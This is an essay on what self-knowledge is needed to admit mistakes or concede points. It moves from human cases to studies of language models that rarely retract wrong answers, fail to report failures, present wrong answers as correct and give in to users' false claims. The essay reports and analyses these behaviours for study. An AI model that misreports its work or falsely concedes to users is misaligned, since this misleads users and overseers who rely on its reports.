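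Qwen's improvement after training is also ambiguous. It may have learned a new skill for reporting the effect of hints, or it may have stopped denying an effect it could already detect. The second explanation would be better if a few examples of candor on unrelated subjects had produced the same improvement. Li and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples, which makes a new skill more likely. Even a model that has learned to deny an influence may be doing so out of habit, as Gemma seemed to when it denied noticing injected concepts, rather than to mislead anyone.

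Models could avoid many false explanations without learning anything more about themselves. If a prompt includes a professor's opinion, the model can say that the opinion may have swayed its answer. After adding 36 and 59, it can say that carrying the one is a way to check the sum, which is true regardless of how the model calculated it.

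## What must one know to admit an error or concede a point?

How much self-knowledge people need to admit a mistake depends on how much they claim about themselves. A referee who wrongly criticized a paper's statistics could tell the editor that her criticism was false, that she was wrong to believe it, or that she was wrong because she trusted a bad source. Saying that the criticism was false takes very little self-knowledge, and explaining why she made the mistake takes the most.

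### Ways of admitting a mistake

To say honestly "my criticism was false", the referee needs a record of what she wrote and a view about the statistics. She can get both by rereading her report and rechecking the numbers, even if she has forgotten writing the report. She needn't have believed the criticism when she made it. If she invented it to hold back a rival, she can still truthfully say that it was false, though she should also admit that she made it up, which is worse than making a mistake.

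Someone who admits "I was wrong to believe it" must know what she used to believe, and people who change their minds often misremember this. Wolfe and Williams (2018) studied this problem in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*. According to The Psychologist, students first rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Several weeks later, they read a text arguing for or against spanking, rated their belief again, and tried to recall their first rating. Their recollections tended to shift toward what they now believed. Wolfe says in Grand Valley State University's *do you remember changing your mind* that people whose beliefs have changed tend not to remember believing otherwise.

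Someone who says "I never thought that" may therefore be sincere, and a person who rarely admits to having been wrong may be forgetful rather than dishonest. The referee is better placed than the students to know what she used to believe, because she has her report. But the report records what she said, so it is good evidence of what she believed only if she was sincere when she wrote it.

"Wrong to believe it" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that her belief was false or that she shouldn't have held it. If the journal sent her a copy of the paper with misprinted figures, her belief was false but reasonable. To say that she shouldn't have held it, she has to know what evidence she had at the time as well as what she concluded from it.

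Suppose someone blames her mistake on an old textbook with a faulty rule about sample sizes. She can discover that the rule is faulty by consulting a newer book. But the textbook explains her mistake only if she based her belief on it, which is hard to know. She could instead admit only that the textbook she cited is out of date, which is true whether or not it persuaded her.

### Granting a point and changing one's mind

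Concessions differ in the same way. If the paper's author points out that the sample was 400 people, not 40, the referee can check the paper and grant the point. She can also work out from the paper whether the larger sample weakens the case for rejecting it. But whether she herself should become less confident depends on what her confidence was based on. A small calculation shows how much difference a mistake about that can make.

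A doctor wants to know whether a supplement helps people sleep, and she starts with even odds, or 50%. Study A's result is four times as likely if the supplement works as it is if the supplement doesn't, so A has a likelihood ratio of 4. Study B has a ratio of 3. If the studies are independent, she multiplies:

1 × 4 × 3 = 12

The odds are now 12 to 1 that the supplement works, a probability of 12/13, or 92%. Then she learns that someone fabricated the data in study A. That study is no longer evidence either way, so the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%.

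If she wrongly thinks her view rests on B alone, she will grant that A is worthless but stay at 92%, and she may even feel she has conceded gracefully. If she wrongly thinks it rests on A alone, she will concede too much and go back to 50%.

She can avoid both mistakes without introspecting. If she still has the studies, she can start again from even odds, count only B, and reach 75%, whatever she used to think her view rested on. She might also notice that B alone could not have taken her from 50% to 92%. Knowing her basis matters more when she can't reassess the evidence. People are often in that position because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* notes, they lose track of the reasons behind their beliefs. Suppose she remembers only that she was 92% sure. If A contributed to that figure, she should divide her odds by 4. If she never read A, and her confidence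 came from B and some other study with a ratio of 4, the news about A should leave her at 92%. She can't tell which to do unless she knows something about how she became so confident.

Contrary evidence is easier to handle. Suppose A is sound, but a new, independent study has a result that is four times as likely if the supplement *doesn't* work. She multiplies her odds by 1/4 and again gets 3 to 1. She needs to know her current odds for this calculation, but not where they came from.

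### Does losing a reason require knowing that one had it?

Philosophers call the contrary study a rebutting defeater, because it counts against the belief itself. The fabrication is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the connection between a reason and the conclusion without suggesting that the supplement fails. Melis (2014) argues in *Understanding Undermining Defeat* that undercutting evidence pushes a person to reflect on how she formed her belief, whereas contrary evidence need not.

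Scott Sturgeon goes further and holds that undercutting evidence removes justification only when combined with a belief about one's own basis. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, discusses a version of his example in which a milk taster thinks she judges milk by taste but really judges it by smell. She decides that a batch is fine, and then someone tells her, wrongly, that she is hallucinating a smell. Sturgeon thinks she is still justified in believing that the milk is fine, since she doesn't think she used her nose. If she knew how she judged milk, she would lose that justification.

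McGrath accepts this verdict about perception but not about inference. In another of Sturgeon's examples, a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote. Because 87% say Republican, she concludes that about 87% of Texans will vote that way. She then comes to believe that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. McGrath argues that people are epistemically responsible for the actual basis of their beliefs. The pollster therefore can't reasonably keep her conclusion, even if she has never thought about what it rests on or sincerely believes that it rests on something else.

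On this view, the doctor is unjustified in staying at 92%, however sincerely she says that A never mattered to her. That seems right. Her mistake about herself has led her to reason badly about the supplement, but she hasn't misrepresented how things seem to her. If she had good reason to suspect that A had influenced her and preferred not to check, the criticism made of the referee who wants to think herself fair-minded would also apply to her.

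### Reasoning with other people

Winokur argues in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* that people reason together better if each has a special and especially secure way of knowing her own beliefs. In Winokur's example, Maya believes climate change is an existential threat and wants to convince Roman. She argues with him only because she thinks they disagree. If Roman were as good a judge of her beliefs as she is, he could persuade her that she already agrees with him. She would then drop the subject without hearing any argument about the climate. Winokur calls her Roman's "epistemic hostage" and adds that she would stop looking for others to argue with, since she would no longer think she disagreed with them.

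Winokur raises two further problems for the theory that people know their own beliefs by inference, as they know other people's. If the theory were true, Maya and Roman could reasonably keep asking each other for evidence about what they believe, which would slow them down. They might also never settle that question, and so never get to discussing the climate. Cassam could reply that Maya has better evidence about her beliefs than Roman does because she knows her own feelings and memories. Winokur answers that she may sometimes lack such evidence or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

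These arguments show that self-knowledge is useful, but not that an honest exchange requires it. They also fit transparency better than inner observation. If Roman tells Maya that she doesn't really think climate change is a threat, her best defense is to consider the climate and say that it obviously is. Winokur gives a similar example of a woman whose friend accuses her of only pretending to herself that she loves comic books. The woman normally responds by explaining what is lovable about comic books, not by producing evidence about her mind.

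Transparency protects Maya much less if Roman misleads her about her reasons. He could tell her that she believes in the threat only because of a documentary he has just discredited. She can find good reasons for her view by thinking about melting ice and rising temperatures, but she won't learn from this whether the documentary convinced her. She doesn't have to settle that question to go on discussing the climate. She can concede that the documentary may have convinced her and offer better evidence.

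Winokur also concedes that people could reason together without any beliefs about their own minds. In an example from Annalisa Coliva, someone judges that a claim is true, gives evidence for it, and withdraws the claim when necessary. But when asked whether she *believes* the claim, she can't answer, because she lacks the concept of belief. Winokur's argument doesn't apply to her, because Roman can't give her false beliefs about what she believes if she has no beliefs on that subject.

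### Responding to reasons without reflection

Coliva's example suggests that a person can concede a point just by responding to it. In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann defends the more general view that rationality consists in responding properly to reasons. Adults sometimes do this by reflecting on their beliefs, but small children and some animals can do it without reflection. Hofmann also discusses an account by Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan, on which someone believes something for a good reason if her belief depends on her ability to revise it when the reason is no longer good. She needs this ability, but she doesn't need any beliefs about her reasons.

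John McDowell and Matthew Boyle disagree. They think a rational person responds to reasons *as* reasons, which requires being able to ask whether something really is a reason for her to believe or act as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* similarly observes that nobody can begin evaluating her reasons without knowing what they are.

Undercutting evidence seems to support McDowell and Boyle, because it concerns the link between a reason and a belief. Hofmann describes a parent who tells a child to ignore a thermometer whenever a red light is on. The parent means that the child should stop forming beliefs from the reading. A child without the concept of belief may instead conclude that the temperature *isn't* what the thermometer shows, which mistakes undercutting evidence for contrary evidence. Hofmann allows that people normally need the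 concept of belief to learn the difference, but he denies that a rational believer must be able to respond to undercutting evidence. To act rationally, a creature needs beliefs that it formed for good reasons, but it can often manage without the ability to drop them in response to undercutting evidence. For example, someone who hears the doorbell and believes a visitor is at the door will drop the belief after a while, even without evidence that the doorbell is unreliable.

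Hofmann's view is plausible in the doorbell case, but people in an argument often concede that a study or a witness was unreliable. McGrath's pollster example is a better defense of unreflective concession. The pollster can understand that coin flips provide no evidence about an election, and give up her conclusion, while thinking only about voters. If she also tells her colleagues "this has changed my mind", she makes a claim about herself and needs to know what she believed before.

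### When models take back an answer

A language model usually has the record it needs to admit a false statement, since its earlier words are part of the text it is processing. It may also have the relevant facts. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied models that had both and still failed to correct themselves.

Researchers asked three small models questions that often produce wrong answers, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept only the wrong answers that a model contradicted in this way. Then they put each wrong answer back after the original question and let the model continue writing. The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question. When a model retracted an answer, it was usually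 right to do so.

To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained probes on the models' activations for unrelated trivia questions to distinguish true answers from false ones. They treated a probe's output as the model's belief about its answer at that moment. The probes were not very good at identifying which of the model's own answers were correct, but they were much better at predicting which ones it would retract. The models seem to have believed their wrong answers when they gave them, even though they could produce the correct facts when asked another way.

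Yang and Jia then altered the activations at the last piece of the answer. Pushing a model toward treating its answer as false made it retract more than 70% of all its answers, including correct ones, while pushing it the other way made it retract almost none. The push toward "false" also made the models more likely to keep writing and check the answer. Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped right after its answer on 74% of the questions about people such as politicians and writers, but hardly ever did so after this push.

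These results suggest that the models weren't hiding errors they had noticed. They are a little like a person who knows where Clinton was born but doesn't think of it when answering. That person needs to think about Clinton again, and better introspection wouldn't obviously help. However, the probes may have detected something narrower than belief, such as a readiness to say "no, that's wrong". Yang and Jia also left out reasoning models, which often retract answers as they work.

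### Admitting failure

A model may not report that it failed even when it can easily check its work. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbers and asked them to combine these into an expression that equals a target. Anyone can check the expression by calculating its value, so the model can admit failure without knowing anything about its internal states.

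The researchers started with a small Qwen model that had learned from examples to report its failures. They then trained it 20 separate times, rewarding it only for correct solutions. The 20 models were similarly capable, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers during training were enough to produce a similar spread. The share also varied widely across eight training runs of a much larger model that the researchers had prompted to report its failures.

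The same instability appeared in a behavior unrelated to admissions. When the training examples included the phrase "Thanks for the question" but gave no rule for when to use it, some models never used it and others used it up to 90% of the time. With a clear rule, nearly all of them followed it perfectly. Training had rewarded neither thanks nor candor, so both could vary. If honesty is a settled disposition, candor that arises by chance in one round of training isn't enough to make a model honest.

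Feng and colleagues divide an admission into three stages, in which the model checks its answer, begins a report, and completes it. In the arithmetic task, the models nearly always reached a point where they could have begun a report, but differed greatly in how often they went on to admit failure. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Telling the model that a checker had found its answer incorrect did not make admissions more consistent. So the obstacle seems to have been partly the format, and knowing about the failure was not enough to overcome it.

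The failures that models didn't admit would also differ morally if a person had made them. Sometimes the model simply stopped, but in 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the training run, it presented a wrong answer as correct. A person who stops without comment may be leaving others to find the error. One who says "this works" without checking is bullshitting in King's sense, and one who says it after finding that it doesn't work is lying. The experiment doesn't show which of these the models resemble, because it doesn't establish whether they had recognized the failure.

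Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI took a more direct approach in 2025 and explicitly rewarded models for confessing. Such a reward depends on how well the judge can tell whether a confession is true. If the judge overlooks a failure, the model may learn to leave it out, and if the judge rewards confession for its own sake, the model may learn to confess to things it hasn't done. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) described a similar problem. One of the types of inaccurate self-report it identified was a model claiming distinctive habits it didn't have. Such claims are worse than silence for someone investigating the model, because they send the investigation in the wrong direction.

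### Giving in to the user

Models also admit errors they haven't made. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, a model may apologize and adopt the user's answer, which researchers call sycophancy. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in uncomfortable conversations and found that newer models gave in less often.

When models do give in, they often don't know the answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had users push a wrong answer or a contestable opinion for three turns in conversations with eight recent models. With reasoning switched off, the models ended up accepting only 1.3% of false claims about well-established facts. On logic puzzles, they accepted 6.4% of wrong answers that a single clue could refute, but 48% of those that took 12 or 16 clues to refute.

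The researchers then split the harder puzzles by whether a model could solve them without pressure. Models adopted the user's answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. With maximum reasoning, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, solved almost all the harder puzzles and never gave in on one, so they had needed to know more about the puzzles rather than about themselves.

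Other studies find that models also abandon answers they seem sure of. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions up to 100 times each. After a model chose an answer, they suggested a new, incorrect option. Models that had given the same answer every time still switched in 10% to 29% of cases on average, depending on the subject, compared with 30% to 40% when their answers had varied. For GPT-5.4 on economics questions, the rates were 5.5% and 21.9%.

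Guo and colleagues call the switches from unanimous answers "pure sycophancy" because they take the model to have been certain. But a model can be consistent without being sure, as the experiments on confidence showed. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), whether a model deferred more often when it lacked the answer or when it had answered correctly depended on the model. A Llama model deferred more often on questions it couldn't answer (41% to 42% of trials) than on those it had answered correctly (23% to 32%). The reverse was true of a GPT model, with 14% to 15% on questions it couldn't answer and 17% to 19% on those it had answered correctly.

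Models sometimes change an answer when no one has disagreed with it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case from a model early in its training. Researchers wrote a verdict into the conversation as though the model had given it, and the user then said only that they had been looking at the question again that evening. The model abandoned the verdict with an average probability of 46%. Counting all these reversals as sycophancy would greatly exaggerate the effect of pressure.

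A user's disagreement can also be a good reason to reconsider. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, treats the user's opinion as possible evidence. Suppose a model is 92% sure of an answer, or about 12 to 1, and users are four times as likely to object when such an answer is wrong as when it is right. After an objection, its odds should fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, so it should keep its answer with less confidence. It should switch only if users are more than 12 times as likely to object when the answer is wrong. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, unlike someone who updates by this kind of calculation.

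A user who only repeats a claim adds no new evidence. Yang and colleagues found that 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end of a conversation began when the user first pushed back. The other 16%, which began after later pushes, are harder to defend as responses to evidence, though the model could have rechecked its answer in the meantime.

### Is giving in a concession?

A model that says "you're right" while still treating the user's claim as false has not been persuaded. Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that sycophantic models do this. He examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in 12 open-weight models. Many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements also responded most strongly when a user expressed a false belief. When he disabled these heads in the small model Gemma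 2 2B, its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed.

Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. The experiment shows that the shared heads help Gemma resist the user. But a signal that marks a statement as false may not be a belief, especially if the model can judge facts equally well without the heads that carry the signal. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also points to a different process. In that study, models answered a question after the user had stated a wrong opinion. The opinion affected processing several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and then biased what the model retrieved. Such a model may never reach the right answer in that conversation, and so may not be overriding one when it agrees with the user.

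People can concede without changing their minds if they make clear what they are conceding. The referee might tell the editor, "I still think the paper is flawed, but I'll drop the objection." This misleads nobody. She could also grant the author's premise for the sake of argument. But if she says "you've convinced me" when she is unconvinced, she is insincere, and the author gets a false idea of how strong his reply was. A model's reply "you're right, I apologize for my mistake" also implies that it was wrong, not only that it will stop arguing.

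Researchers could test whether a model has really changed its view by checking what it does next in the same conversation. If it accepts the user's figure for a drug dose but then uses its own earlier figure to calculate how many tablets to order, its concession was only verbal. Asking again in a new conversation is a poorer test, because even a model that was persuaded might return to its old answer without the user's argument in its context.

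Many of the models in these studies probably had no settled view to abandon. A model that can't solve a puzzle isn't lying when it defers to someone who sounds certain. But if it says its earlier answer was a mistake, it claims to have found an error when it can't tell whether there was one. It could instead say that it can't verify either answer.
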